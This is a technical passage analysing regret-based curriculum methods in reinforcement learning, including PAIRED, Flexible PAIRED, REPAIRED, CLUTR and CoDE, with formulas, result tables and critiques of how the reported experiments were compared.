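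The experiments tested imitation with and without an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The bonus rewards the agents and the teacher for keeping entropy high, which encourages them to try alternatives. The CarRacing column shows average return on the 20 test tracks. The maze columns show the share of episodes solved on 12 unfamiliar mazes, averaged over five training runs.

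| Training method | CarRacing | Mazes, 25 steps | Mazes, 0–60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| One-way imitation | 129 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Two-way imitation | 220 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Entropy bonus and one-way imitation | 386 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Entropy bonus and two-way imitation | 641 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Replay method for comparison | 531 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

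The replay method is Robust PLR in the first two columns and ACCEL in the third. Like Robust PLR, ACCEL replays levels with high estimated regret, but it also makes small random changes to them to create new levels.

The best result for imitation is in CarRacing, where two-way imitation with the entropy bonus beat Robust PLR on 19 of the 20 tracks. The teacher also built harder tracks, with sharper turns. The comparison slightly favors the tuned methods, because three of the test tracks were also used to choose their settings. But the 110-point difference in average return is large compared with the standard errors of about 7.

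### How much of the improvement comes from imitation

Most of the recovery in CarRacing came from the entropy bonus, which alone raised the average return from 26 to 498 and got training out of the cycle of simple tracks. Two-way imitation alone raised it only to 220. This suggests that the protagonist's main problem was too little exploration, which a demonstrator can only partly make up for.

Adding two-way imitation to the bonus gained another 143 points. Adding one-way imitation instead lost 112 points and lowered the return on all 20 tracks. If the benefit came simply from a weak driver copying a good one, one-way imitation should have helped too. A plausible explanation is that two-way imitation also holds the antagonist back, which keeps the agents closer together and reduces the reward for building easy tracks that only the antagonist can drive. Mediratta and colleagues did not test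 this explanation separately.

The effects of imitation and the entropy bonus are hard to separate because the settings for imitation also used a smaller bonus. In CarRacing, the listed entropy coefficients were 0.05 for the agents and 0.1 for the teacher with the bonus alone, but 0.005 and 0.05 with imitation. The smaller bonus could therefore explain part of the loss from one-way imitation, though two-way imitation produced a gain despite it. The listed settings for one-way and two-way imitation were the same, so the difference between their results (386 and 641, respectively) is better evidence that the direction of imitation matters.

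The maze results have the same problem. With 25 steps, the solved share rose from 0.45 to 0.59 with one-way imitation, but the teacher's entropy coefficient was also five times as large. With 0 to 60 steps, the solved share fell from 0.52 to 0.47, but the coefficient was a tenth as large with imitation as without it. That drop is also well within the uncertainty, since the standard error of the 0.52 is 0.13.

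In several cases, imitation made the agents less robust. With 25 steps and no entropy bonus, either kind of imitation reduced the solved share from 0.24 to 0.18 overall, and from 0.27 to zero on the Labyrinth maze. Even with the bonus, two-way imitation reduced the solved share on the Sixteen Rooms maze from 0.68 to 0.14, although it improved performance in two corridor mazes. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the antagonist did not need to copy the protagonist because the two were already performing about equally well.

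Imitation may also weaken the teacher's signal. If the two agents became identical, their expected score gap would be zero on every level, regardless of the true regret. Imitation is therefore risky when the agents already score similarly, and makes more sense when one has a large, persistent lead.

Further maze experiments replaced the learned teacher with a program that edits levels at random and keeps those with a large two-agent gap. With one-way imitation, this version solved 79% of test episodes, compared with 75% for ACCEL. Adding the entropy bonus reduced its score to 61%. With no learned teacher, the bonus could only affect the agents, so its benefit in the earlier maze experiments may have come mainly from keeping the teacher's levels varied. This is weak evidence because the runs used untuned default settings.

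With a simulated two-legged walker, the same kind of teacher with two-way imitation and the bonus did better than ACCEL on pits and stumps but worse on stairs and rough ground.

### Levels that both agents fail

Imitation and a better average don't help on a level that neither agent has solved. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* criticizes PAIRED on this point. In the version it describes, the antagonist's only reward is the gap between the two agents' returns, given at the end of the episode. If both agents always fail, this reward is always zero and the antagonist learns nothing from it, even when the level is feasible.

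The teacher may even favour such levels. Given only L3 and the impossible L5 from the running example, it would build L5 because its reward would rise from −0.5 to 0, even though both agents' returns would fall to zero.

Average returns can hide the problem. If half the levels are trivial and half are never solved, both agents average 0.5 and appear evenly matched on levels of medium difficulty. The share of levels that neither agent has ever solved is therefore worth recording. In a maze, a shortest-path program can then determine how many of these are solvable. If many are, the teacher should build easier levels for a while, or the agents need a reward for partial progress, although such a reward can give impossible levels some regret.

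FARR replaces the antagonist with a separate reference policy for each setting, which takes a lot of compute. In the 2026 paper's experiments, FARR was allotted 50,000 PPO steps to compute each best response and added three settings per iteration. PAIRED's teacher sampled 32 settings per iteration, so training a reference policy for each of them with the same allotment would take 1.6 million steps per iteration.

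### Learning which levels are feasible

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* proposes Feasibility-Guided Exploration, which has no antagonist. It keeps a list of every level the agent has solved at any point in training and trains a classifier to predict which levels are feasible. This is difficult because, although one success proves that a level is feasible in these deterministic tasks, a failure may only mean that the agent is not good enough yet.

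The classifier learns from a mixture of levels on the solved list, all labelled feasible, and recent episodes, labelled by whether the agent succeeded. Let α be the share of examples from the solved list, d(θ) how often level θ appears among those examples, ρ(θ) how often it appears in recent episodes, and p(θ) the agent's current success rate on it. A perfectly trained classifier would give the level a score of

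$$q(\theta)=\frac{\alpha\,d(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,p(\theta)\,\rho(\theta)}{\alpha\,d(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,\rho(\theta)}.$$

An impossible level always scores 0 because it never appears on the solved list and its success rate is zero. If α = 0.5 and a previously solved level is equally common on the list and in recent episodes, its score is (1 + p)/2, where p is the agent's current success rate. This is at least 0.5 even if the agent has forgotten how to solve the level. The experiments used 0.5 for both α and the threshold, so the classifier would still count the level as feasible. If the level were twice as common in recent episodes as on the list, p would have to be at least 25% for the level to pass.

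A feasible level that the agent has never solved also scores 0, so the classifier can't separate L4 from L5 in advance. The method therefore keeps practising on both. It draws 88% of its training levels from those the classifier currently labels infeasible, 10% from a store of previously solved levels on which the agent was predicted to do badly, and 2% from the original distribution. Once the agent solves a level, that level joins the solved list.

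In the original distribution of one test environment, 90% of levels are easy, 9.99% are impossible and only 0.01% are hard but feasible. Once the classifier has learned to recognize the easy levels, the agent practises on the hard ones about nine times as often as it would with random sampling. But it also spends almost all of its training on impossible levels, which outnumber the hard ones by 999 to 1.

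The paper reports that its method achieves over 50% more coverage of challenging starting conditions than the best existing method. In a task with a one-legged robot, the method spent about a third of its samples on a gap between two platforms and eventually learned to avoid falling through. PAIRED and FARR did not concentrate on the gap in the same way. The paper attributes this largely to errors in their regret estimates, but it cites earlier work to support this explanation rather than measuring the errors in this task.

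The evaluation counted a level as feasible only if any tested method solved it. This leaves out feasible levels that every method failed, so the scores may overstate how much of the feasible set each method covers. The results do show that practising on unsolved levels is useful, because removing it substantially reduced coverage in a driving task.

In PAIRED, a list of past successes could also improve the regret estimate. If the agents had solved L1, L2 and L3 at least once, one could set the best return on each level to 1 and subtract the protagonist's success rate. This would give the levels' true regrets of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, however weak the antagonist is now. The method requires deterministic levels and a reward that depends only on success.

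### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist catches up, gap falls to zero, difficulty stops rising | Antagonist has stopped improving, unless both agents are already optimal | Run saved copies of the antagonist on fixed, harder levels that are solvable | Encourage the antagonist to explore; add some random levels |
| Both agents earn nothing on many levels, gap is zero there | Levels are impossible or too hard for both agents | Count levels that neither agent has solved; use a planner to test whether they are solvable | Build easier levels; keep a list of solved levels; train a feasibility classifier |
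| Return curves overlap early on, gap moves around zero | Agents are too similar for the gap to stand out from the noise | Repeat the same levels without training and compare the gaps | Run more episodes; use max-minus-mean if success isn't luck; avoid strong imitation |
| Antagonist stays high, protagonist stays low, levels get simpler | Antagonist is too far ahead and the protagonist isn't learning | Train a new agent on the simple levels alone | Add an entropy bonus first, then test two-way imitation |

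## Letting the two agents swap roles

On L3 in the running example, the antagonist is the weaker agent and the two-agent gap is negative, so PAIRED's teacher avoids the level even though the antagonist has plenty to learn there. Gur and colleagues dropped the fixed roles in Flexible PAIRED, where whichever agent does better on a level serves as the antagonist for that level. The teacher is then rewarded for building levels where either agent lags behind the other. But neither agent always shares the teacher's goal, and PAIRED's main guarantee depends on having one that does. Experimental results are mixed on whether the change is worthwhile.

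### How the flexible estimate works

Let R_A and R_P be the two agents' returns on the same level. The flexible estimate is the better return minus the average of the two:

$$F=\max(R_A,R_P)-\tfrac12(R_A+R_P)=\tfrac12\,|R_A-R_P|.$$

The second form follows because the average lies halfway between the two returns, so the better agent's return exceeds it by half the difference between them. The estimate is therefore half the absolute value of the ordinary gap. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is at most 0.5.

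The two agents start with separate, randomly initialized policies. In each training step, the teacher builds one level and each agent plays it once. The teacher is trained with F as its reward, while each agent is trained on its own ordinary return, so an agent learns the same way whether or not it is currently the reference.

The table gives the estimate for each of the five levels, calculated both from the agents' success rates and as the average result when each agent plays one episode.

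| Level | True regret of protagonist | Two-agent gap | Flexible, from success rates | Flexible, one episode each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| L2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| L3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| L4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L3 moves from last place to a tie for first. That ranking is too high if only the protagonist matters, because its regret on L3 is 0.2. The tie makes sense for the pair, since the flexible estimate equals the two agents' average regret minus the better agent's regret. The optimal return appears in both terms and cancels. On L2 and L3, the average regret is 0.45 and the better agent's is 0.2, so the estimate is 0.25 on both levels.

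The error now depends on how far the better agent falls short of the optimal policy. On L3, that shortfall drops from 0.7 to 0.2. On L4 it stays at 1, so L4 still scores the same as the impossible L5.

Gur and colleagues describe a similar problem on a shopping site where only one of many buttons leads to the account page. Both agents mostly receive penalties within a narrow range, so even the flexible estimate is small and uninformative. To address this, they gave the teacher a separate difficulty budget.

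### How much of the signal is chance

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, one episode each gives F = 0.5 when exactly one agent succeeds and F = 0 otherwise. Let p_A and p_P be the agents' success rates and m the average of the two. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[F]=\tfrac12\big[p_A(1-p_P)+p_P(1-p_A)\big]=m(1-m)+\left(\frac{p_A-p_P}{2}\right)^2 .$$

This formula follows from the definition but is not a published result. The squared term measures the difference in ability. The other term, m(1 − m), remains even if the agents are identical. Two agents that both succeed with probability p get an average of p(1 − p), which is also the learnability score. On L2, about 0.25 of the 0.31 comes from m(1 − m) and only 0.06 from the antagonist's lead.

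The effect is stronger early in training. For the earlier pair of agents with success rates of 12% and 10%, the flexible estimate averages 0.098, of which 0.0001 comes from the difference in ability. With one episode per agent on each level, it takes about 17 levels for the average to be two standard errors above zero, compared with nearly 2,000 for the ordinary gap.

The teacher therefore gets a steady signal, but it mostly identifies levels that the agents solve inconsistently. Such levels can be good training material, unless the inconsistency comes from randomness in the level itself.

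Averaging each agent's return over several episodes before comparing the two agents reduces the part of the estimate that is due to chance. With ten episodes each on L2, the average estimate falls from 0.31 to about 0.25, and nearly all of that 0.25 reflects the antagonist's real lead.

### What the teacher loses without a fixed ally

In ordinary PAIRED, any improvement in the antagonist's return on a level raises the teacher's reward there. With the flexible estimate, an agent's improvement raises the teacher's reward on levels where that agent is ahead and lowers it where it is behind. PAIRED's minimax-regret theorem no longer applies, because it requires the teacher and one particular antagonist to form a joint best response, and here the agent acting as antagonist can change from level to level. *CLUTR* (Azad, Gur and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that the flexible version lacks the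 robustness guarantee but reports that it works better in practice.

With flexible roles, PAIRED also loses its weaker guarantee that, in any equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The two mazes with an invisible goal, where a correct turn earns 1 and a wrong one −1, give a counterexample. Suppose one agent always turns left, the other always turns right, and the teacher builds both mazes equally often. Each agent averages 0 and would still average 0 if it turned the other way, so neither can gain by changing direction.

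One agent earns 1 and the other −1 on both mazes, so the flexible estimate is always 1. If returns can't go outside that range, this is the highest reward the teacher could get, so it has no incentive to build any other maze, even if neither agent has learned to solve some ordinary mazes. With fixed roles, the teacher would do better to build only the maze where the antagonist wins, and the protagonist would then learn to turn the same way. The example proves that such an equilibrium exists but doesn't show that training is likely to reach it.

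### Fixed roles did better in mazes

Dennis and colleagues had already tested role swapping in an appendix to the original PAIRED paper. They suspected that a fixed antagonist might get stuck and limit the difficulty of the mazes, so they tried two alternatives. One was the flexible estimate, with two agents and a single teacher. The other used a population of agents, each of which played the maze once. The teacher's reward was the best agent's return minus the population's average. This version also had several teachers and picked one at random for each episode.

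Over five training runs, both alternatives did worse than the fixed antagonist on measures of complexity, including the number of walls and the length of the mazes the agents solved. They also did worse on unfamiliar test mazes, although they still did better than training on random levels or with the hostile teacher. Dennis and colleagues link the worse results to the loss of coordination between teacher and antagonist, and call for tests in other domains.

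That explanation is plausible, but the methods differed in more than the roles. The fixed-role method used the antagonist's best return from several episodes, while the alternatives used one episode per agent. On a solvable level where each agent succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of four episodes succeeds 34% of the time. The max-minus-mean estimate then averages 0.24, while the flexible estimate averages 0.09 with one episode each. The fixed-role teacher therefore received a larger reward for building levels at the edge of the agents' ability. In the population version, each teacher also built only a share of the levels, so it had less experience to learn from.

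### Flexible roles did better on web pages

Gur and colleagues trained agents to fill in forms and navigate websites. Their teacher builds a site by choosing a number of pages and placing elements on them, such as text boxes, menus and product displays. It chooses from 40 kinds of element, 26 of which add something to the agent's task. A first-name box, for example, adds a first name to the instructions. The other 14 are mostly distractions. The teacher can also skip a placement, which keeps the site smaller.

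An agent chooses a page element and the information to enter in it. It receives partial credit for each correct entry, loses a small amount at every step, and gets 1 for success or −1 for failure at the end. The test sites, which it never sees in training, cover logging in, entering an address, paying, booking a flight and shopping, each at four levels of difficulty.

Fixed-role PAIRED failed to learn in this environment, while Flexible PAIRED did considerably better. Flexible PAIRED with the difficulty budget had the best results, with success rates above 80% on some of the easiest tasks.

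Gur and colleagues attribute the failure to the two agents earning similar returns, especially early on, which makes the ordinary gap very small. This can't be the whole explanation, because the flexible estimate from the same two returns is only half the size of that gap. The more important change is probably that the flexible estimate can't be negative, so chance differences no longer cancel out when the teacher averages over many sites.

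But this explanation depends on how the fixed-role baseline worked. Gur and colleagues define its regret estimate as the antagonist's best return over M episodes minus the protagonist's average return, but they do not state M. If M was 1, the estimate was just the difference between the two agents' returns, and it kept changing sign. If M was larger, the estimate would have been positive on average even for two equal agents.

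This may help reconcile the two experiments. In their best maze runs, Dennis and colleagues used the antagonist's best return and replaced negative estimates with zero, so the fixed-role teacher already had a steady positive signal and flexible roles could add little. Gur and colleagues do not mention this clipping, so their fixed-role teacher may have had much more to gain from a different estimate.

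The maze and web tasks also differ in their rewards. If both maze agents fail, each gets zero, so the flexible estimate is zero too. Web agents can fill in different numbers of fields correctly even when both fail, so the flexible teacher gets some signal before either agent completes a site.

### Car racing adds a third comparison

Azad and colleagues compared the two estimates on the CarRacing task, averaging over ten training runs. On the 20 Formula One test tracks, PAIRED's average return was 26 with fixed roles and 257 with the flexible estimate. The flexible runs trained for only 2 million steps, compared with 5 million for the fixed-role runs.

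The difference is large, but some of it may come from which agent was tested. A flexible pair has no designated protagonist, so Azad and colleagues tested whichever agent had the higher average training return over the last ten steps. In fixed-role PAIRED, the tested agent is always the protagonist, which tends to become the weaker driver in this task. Testing the fixed-role antagonist as well would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the better agent.

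The shorter training could also have helped. In the runs by Mediratta and colleagues, the fixed-role teacher's tracks became much simpler after 2 million steps, which is when the flexible runs ended.

Despite these possible advantages, Flexible PAIRED scored below training on random tracks, which reached 342 after 5 million steps. CLUTR did better by changing how the teacher builds levels. It first trains a generative model on random levels. The teacher then chooses a point in the model's compressed space, and the model turns it into a complete level, so the teacher no longer places one piece at a time. CLUTR scored 276 with fixed roles and 468 with the flexible estimate. Changing only the level builder therefore helped about as much as changing only the estimate, and changing both helped most.

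The three comparisons differ in several ways at once:

| | Mazes | Web pages | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Dennis and colleagues | Gur and colleagues | Azad and colleagues |
| Reward | Only on reaching the goal | Partial credit, step penalty, final success or failure | For each new piece of track, minus a time penalty |
| Episodes per agent, fixed roles | Several | M, not stated | One in the published algorithm |
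| Episodes per agent, flexible roles | One | One | An average, number not stated |
| Better result | Fixed | Flexible | Flexible |

A more decisive experiment would vary the roles and the number of episodes separately. It could compare half the absolute gap with the clipped gap, max(0, R_A − R_P). Neither is ever negative, and they have the same average for two equal agents, but only the absolute gap lets the protagonist also serve as the reference. Each version would run with one episode per agent and with several, in both mazes and websites, for the same total number of steps. The experiment would then evaluate both agents from every run on the tests.

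If fixed roles did better in mazes regardless of the number of episodes, that would support the coordination explanation. If their advantage disappeared when each agent played only one episode, the original result probably came from taking the antagonist's best return. A more direct test would reassign the roles at set intervals rather than on every level. If coordination matters, results should improve as the intervals get longer, because the teacher and the current antagonist have more time to adapt to each other.

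### How REPAIRED uses two students

REPAIRED (Replay-Enhanced PAIRED) also uses both agents as learners, but their roles in the teacher's reward stay fixed. Jiang and colleagues built it by combining PAIRED's teacher with their replay method, Robust PLR. The protagonist and antagonist each have a separate store of levels. In their experiments, half the time the teacher builds a new level and both agents play it without learning from it. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, and the level can enter each agent's store if its score is high enough. The rest of the time, each agent draws a level from its own store, trains on it and updates its score.

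The published algorithm calculates the protagonist's score from the protagonist's episode, the antagonist's episode and the protagonist's policy. For the antagonist's score, it swaps the two episodes and uses the antagonist's policy. This would let each agent serve as a reference for the other, but on a replay step they usually play different levels, so their returns are not directly comparable.

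In the experiments, the score was MaxMC, the highest return achieved on a level so far in training minus the agent's predicted value. Jiang and colleagues don't specify whether the highest return can come from the other agent's episodes. This could matter a lot for a level that only one agent has solved.

Suppose both agents have played L2 once and the protagonist correctly predicts its own success rate of 0.3. If the record contains only the protagonist's episode, there is a 30% chance that the best return is 1, and the score averages 0. If the agents share a record, there is an 86% chance that at least one has succeeded, and the score averages 0.56, much closer to the true regret of 0.7. L4 scores zero in both cases.

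Jiang and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium if both the teacher and the replay process maximize true regret. In practice, one uses the two-agent gap and the other uses MaxMC. The paper also covers two teachers with different objectives. If the objectives never differ by more than B and each teacher supplies half the levels, an equilibrium of the whole system is within B/2 of an equilibrium for their combined objective. With returns between 0 and 1, B can be large enough to make this guarantee weak.

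REPAIRED improved on PAIRED. After 250 million steps in mazes with up to 25 walls, its average return over eight test mazes was 0.4, compared with 0.2 for PAIRED. On the racing tracks, it scored 293 and PAIRED scored 19 in the same set of runs. But training on random levels did just as well in the mazes and reached 341 on the tracks, and Robust PLR, which has only one agent, scored 0.6 in the mazes and 534 on the tracks. The improvement over PAIRED therefore probably comes more from replay than from having a second student.

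### Which estimate the published versions use

The names of these methods do not always identify the formula behind the teacher's reward. Some papers print a simpler calculation in the algorithm than they use in the experiments:

| Method | Estimate in the published algorithm | Estimate described for the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues | Two-agent gap from one episode each | Max-minus-mean, with negative values set to zero in the best maze runs |
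| Flexible PAIRED, Gur and colleagues | Flexible estimate from one episode each | The same |
| REPAIRED, Jiang and colleagues | Two-agent gap for the teacher, a separate score for replay | MaxMC for replay |
| CLUTR, Azad and colleagues | Two-agent gap from one episode each | Separate runs with the two-agent gap and the flexible estimate |

CLUTR is the easiest paper to misread because its printed algorithm has fixed roles, but its best racing result, 468, comes from the flexible estimate. CLUTR defines that estimate using each agent's average return. If the average covers several episodes, the estimate is less sensitive to chance than the single-episode version.

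The public code for REPAIRED selects the same teacher option as PAIRED and turns on replay. That confirms the fixed roles, but you can't tell from the option's name whether the code uses a maximum, an average or clipping. Anyone comparing these methods should check the line that calculates the teacher's reward and record how many episodes it uses.

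## Using a population to supply the best return

Flexible PAIRED uses the better of two agents as its reference, and the same idea extends to a larger population. With more agents, it is more likely that at least one plays a given level well. *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a population in a method called CoDE (Compositional Design of Environments), designed for tasks made of several parts, such as a website with a form on each page. The paper also shows that a better regret estimate may not be enough to produce a curriculum, so CoDE gives its teacher a second reward for matching the difficulty to the agents' ability. That second reward probably accounts for most of CoDE's gain.

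### How the population estimate works

Each of K agents plays the teacher's level M times. Write R̄ᵢ for agent i's average return over those episodes. The population estimate is the highest average return minus the average over all agents:

$$P=\max_i \bar R_i-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bar R_i .$$

Suppose four agents have average returns of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The average over the group is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.3.

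The best agent is part of the group average, which makes the estimate smaller than its lead over the others. If the best agent averages b and the other K − 1 agents average o between them, then

$$P=b-\frac{b+(K-1)\,o}{K}=\frac{K-1}{K}\,(b-o).$$

In the example, the other three agents average 0.4 and the best agent leads them by 0.4, so the estimate is three quarters of that lead, or 0.3. With two agents the factor is one half, which gives the flexible estimate. The same lead would give 0.2 with two agents and 0.36 with ten, so estimates from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable.

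As with the flexible estimate, the error comes from the best agent's own regret. If the optimal return in the example is 1, the average regret is 0.5 and the best agent's regret is 0.2, so the estimate is 0.2 too low.

The population test in the original PAIRED experiments instead used one episode per agent and took the highest return. Suppose the four averages above are success rates, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The chance that at least one of the four agents succeeds is then 96%, so the single-episode estimate averages 0.46 rather than 0.3. The higher figure is closer to the group's average regret of 0.5, unless success depends on luck.

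CoDE's averaging reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. Gur and colleagues used two episodes per agent. With two episodes each, two identical agents that succeed half the time would still produce an average regret estimate of 0.19, compared with 0.25 with one episode each.

### What more agents add and what they cost

Suppose each agent independently has a 20% chance of having learned to solve a certain hard level. A pair then includes at least one solver 36% of the time, a group of four 59% and a group of ten 89%.

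Treating the agents as independent is optimistic, because CoDE's agents all practise on the same levels with the same kind of reward and are likely to learn the same skills and miss the same ones. If all four agents averaged 0.4 on a level with an optimal return of 1, the estimated regret would be 0, but each agent's true regret would be 0.6. Giving each agent some levels of its own might keep the group more varied, but the agents would then need extra episodes on shared levels for comparison.

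The estimate is also zero wherever no agent succeeds. No agent solves L4, the hard but solvable level in the running example, so it gets the same estimate as the impossible L5, however many agents play them. Suppose that each agent either always solves a level or always fails it, and that j of the K agents solve it. The estimate is then 1 − j/K, unless j is 0, in which case it is 0. With four agents, the teacher gets 0.75 for a level that only one agent can solve, but 0 for a slightly harder level that none of them can solve.

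More agents also need more environment steps. With the same number of episodes per agent, ten agents use five times as many steps on each level as two, so a fixed step budget covers a fifth as many levels. *PACE* (2026), which proposes another way to choose levels, describes training even one explicit antagonist as inefficient. The extra episodes train the extra agents, but that has little value to a developer who needs only one good agent.

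Taking the best of a larger group also favors lucky agents more strongly. If all agents are equally good and the errors in their average returns are roughly normal, the best average is too high by about 0.56 standard deviations with two agents, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. To keep the bias with ten agents as small as it is with two, each agent would have to play about 7.4 times as many episodes, or about 37 times as many per level in total across all agents.

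### Why exact regret can favor the hardest level

Gur and colleagues use a simple chain of states to show that estimation is not the only problem. The agent starts at the left end and can step left or right. It earns +1 if it reaches the right end in time and −1 otherwise. The teacher chooses N, the number of steps to the goal. Every chain is solvable, so the optimal return is always +1.

If the agent steps right with probability p and has just enough time to walk straight to the goal, it succeeds with probability p^N. Its expected return is 2p^N − 1, so its true regret is

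$$\mathrm{Regret}(N)=1-(2p^{N}-1)=2\,(1-p^{N}).$$

For any p between 0 and 1, this regret grows with N, so a teacher that maximizes exact regret builds the longest chain allowed. An untrained agent that steps right half the time solves a chain of length 10 about once in 1,000 tries and a chain of length 20 about once in a million. The agent would almost never earn a positive reward to learn from, and might well learn faster on random levels.

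(The published upper bound on the success rate with extra time is too low. With N = 2, four spare steps and p = 0.5, it gives 0.39, but the actual chance is at least 0.45. This does not affect the example, because the chance of success still approaches zero as the chain grows if the spare time stays fixed.)

The usual argument that PAIRED produces a curriculum assumes that faster solutions get a higher return, but in the chain every success gets the same return. Because the optimal return never changes, maximizing regret is the same as minimizing the agent's return, which is what a hostile teacher does.

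The population estimate differs from exact regret when two equally good agents play one episode each, as the table shows. The values are calculated from the formulas above, not measured in an experiment.

| Chain length | True regret, p = 0.5 | Population estimate, p = 0.5 | True regret, p = 0.9 | Population estimate, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
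| 10 | 2.00 | 0.002 | 1.30 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 2.00 | almost 0 | 1.76 | 0.21 |

The population estimate is highest for the shortest chain at first and for a longer one once the agents improve. This is a sensible curriculum, even though the estimate is far below the true regret on long chains. But the curriculum depends on the reference being weak. If one agent in the population became optimal, the estimate would be proportional to the other agents' regret, and the teacher would go back to building the longest chain.

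A teacher that starts out building long chains also gets almost no reward, so it has to find the shorter ones by chance.

The chain leaves out the small penalty that web agents receive at every step. With a fixed time limit, that penalty slightly favors shorter levels among those the agents always fail. Gur and colleagues argued in their earlier web paper that this incentive makes regret highest on easy sites. But a small penalty may not outweigh the fall in the success rate as a site gets longer.

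### Rewarding the teacher for suitable difficulty

The earlier paper's method, Flexible b-PAIRED, combines the flexible estimate with a budget term. (The b stands for budget.) If sᵢ is the probability that the teacher skips placement i, and R_best is the return of the better agent, the term is

$$B=R_{\text{best}}\sum_i \log s_i .$$

Training minimizes B. Because the logarithms are never positive, the teacher lowers B by skipping less and building a fuller site when R_best is positive, and by skipping more when R_best is negative.

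If each of ten placements has a skip probability of 0.5, the logarithms of those probabilities sum to −6.9. If the skip probability falls to 0.1, they sum to −23. With a best return of 0.8, this change lowers B from −5.5 to −18.4, which is an improvement. With a best return of −0.8, it raises B from 5.5 to 18.4, so the teacher should skip more instead. B therefore gives the teacher a direction in which to change the skip probability even when both agents fail and their returns are equal.

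Gur and colleagues describe the sum as an approximation to the expected number of elements the teacher places, but the approximation can be poor. In this example, the expected number rises only from 5 to 9 and can never exceed 10, while the logarithms have no lower limit. The budget term could therefore outweigh the regret estimate when the teacher almost never skips.

The budget improved both the fixed-role and flexible versions of PAIRED, so its benefit does not depend on which agent serves as the reference. Flexible b-PAIRED also learned faster than Flexible PAIRED on every test site. A simpler curriculum, which added more elements on a fixed schedule, was ahead of Flexible PAIRED early in training but then fell back sharply because the schedule did not adjust to whether the agents were keeping up.

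CoDE's difficulty reward puts the same idea in terms of success and failure thresholds. Let N be the number of elements in the level, N_max the maximum, β the success threshold and δ the failure threshold. The reward is

$$D=\big(\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{best}}>\beta]-\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{best}}<\delta]\big)\,\frac{N}{N_{\max}},$$

where each indicator is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose δ is 0.2, β is 0.6 and the teacher places 6 of a possible 10 elements. It gets 0.6 if the best agent's return is 0.8, nothing if the return is 0.4, and −0.6 if the return is 0.1. After a failure, it could reduce the penalty to −0.2 by placing only 2 elements. In the chain example, this rewards the teacher for the longest chain that the best agent can still solve.

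The difficulty reward also does not separate L4 from L5, since no agent succeeds on either level, but it encourages the teacher to move away from both and build a smaller one. The teacher's full objective is the weighted sum (1 − α)P + αD.

In the experiments, Gur and colleagues set both thresholds to zero. They also replaced N with the negative of the sum of the logarithms above and scaled the result by the best agent's reward. Multiplying by a negative reward would turn the penalty for failure into a bonus, so they presumably used the reward's absolute value. If so, D is the same as the earlier budget term apart from a constant and a reversed sign. The sign is reversed because CoDE's teacher maximizes its objective.

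Both terms rely on the assumption that more elements make a task harder. This is only roughly true on websites, because some elements are just distractions. It would be a bad assumption in mazes, because an extra wall can lengthen the route, leave it unchanged or block it. In preliminary tests, Gur and colleagues found that the budget did not suit tasks without a goal state.

### Results on websites and key-and-door tasks

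The web experiments used the same 40 page elements as the earlier paper, spread over up to ten pages. Gur and colleagues limited CoDE to two agents to make the comparison with PAIRED fair. They trained each method five times and tested the agents on sites the agents had not seen.

The alternatives included the scheduled curriculum, ALP, and random sites, which were so complex that the agents never began to learn. ALP rewards the teacher for the absolute change in a single agent's return from one training step to the next. The table shows the share of tasks that the agents completed.

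| Test site | CoDE | PAIRED | ALP | Scheduled curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 92% | 20% | 23% | 3% |
| Address | 98% | 8% | 15% | 0% |
| Payment | 93% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| Flight booking | 95% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Shopping | 95% | 6% | 6% | 0% |

Gur and colleagues claim that CoDE succeeds about 90% of the time on the hardest tasks and has at least four times the success rate of the strongest alternative. The fourfold figure comes from the login site, where the margin is smallest. On the shopping site, CoDE's success rate is nearly 16 times that of either PAIRED or ALP, though such ratios can easily be inflated when the alternatives almost always fail.

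Results were lower in a separate experiment in which the teacher chose from 3,500 elements taken from 200 real websites. The agents completed 44% to 63% of login tasks on unseen real sites, depending on difficulty, but only 9% to 23% of payment tasks. Gur and colleagues link the uneven results to the training material, which consisted mainly of username, password and address fields.

In the second domain, an agent moves around a grid and completes subtasks such as picking up a key, unlocking a door and putting a ball in a box. The teacher chooses the subtasks, and a program places the objects at random. The agent earns a reward only when it completes a subtask, which takes many steps. CoDE solved 45% of these tasks, and PAIRED solved 16%. Often no agent earned a reward, so the regret estimate was zero and training on regret alone stalled. Adding the difficulty reward improved the results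 considerably.

### How much the estimate contributes

With two agents, CoDE's population estimate is the flexible estimate calculated from average returns. If the reading above is right, its difficulty reward is the earlier budget term in another form. The version of CoDE in these experiments is therefore very close to Flexible b-PAIRED, with two episodes per agent and an explicit weight between the two terms. The results provide very little evidence about larger populations.

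Gur and colleagues tested the population estimate and the difficulty reward separately on the web tasks. Agents trained with the population estimate alone did better than those trained with PAIRED's estimate, especially on flight booking and shopping, where PAIRED stalled, but they learned much more slowly than with full CoDE. The difficulty reward alone was enough for easier tasks such as payment, but it fell behind full CoDE on more complicated ones.

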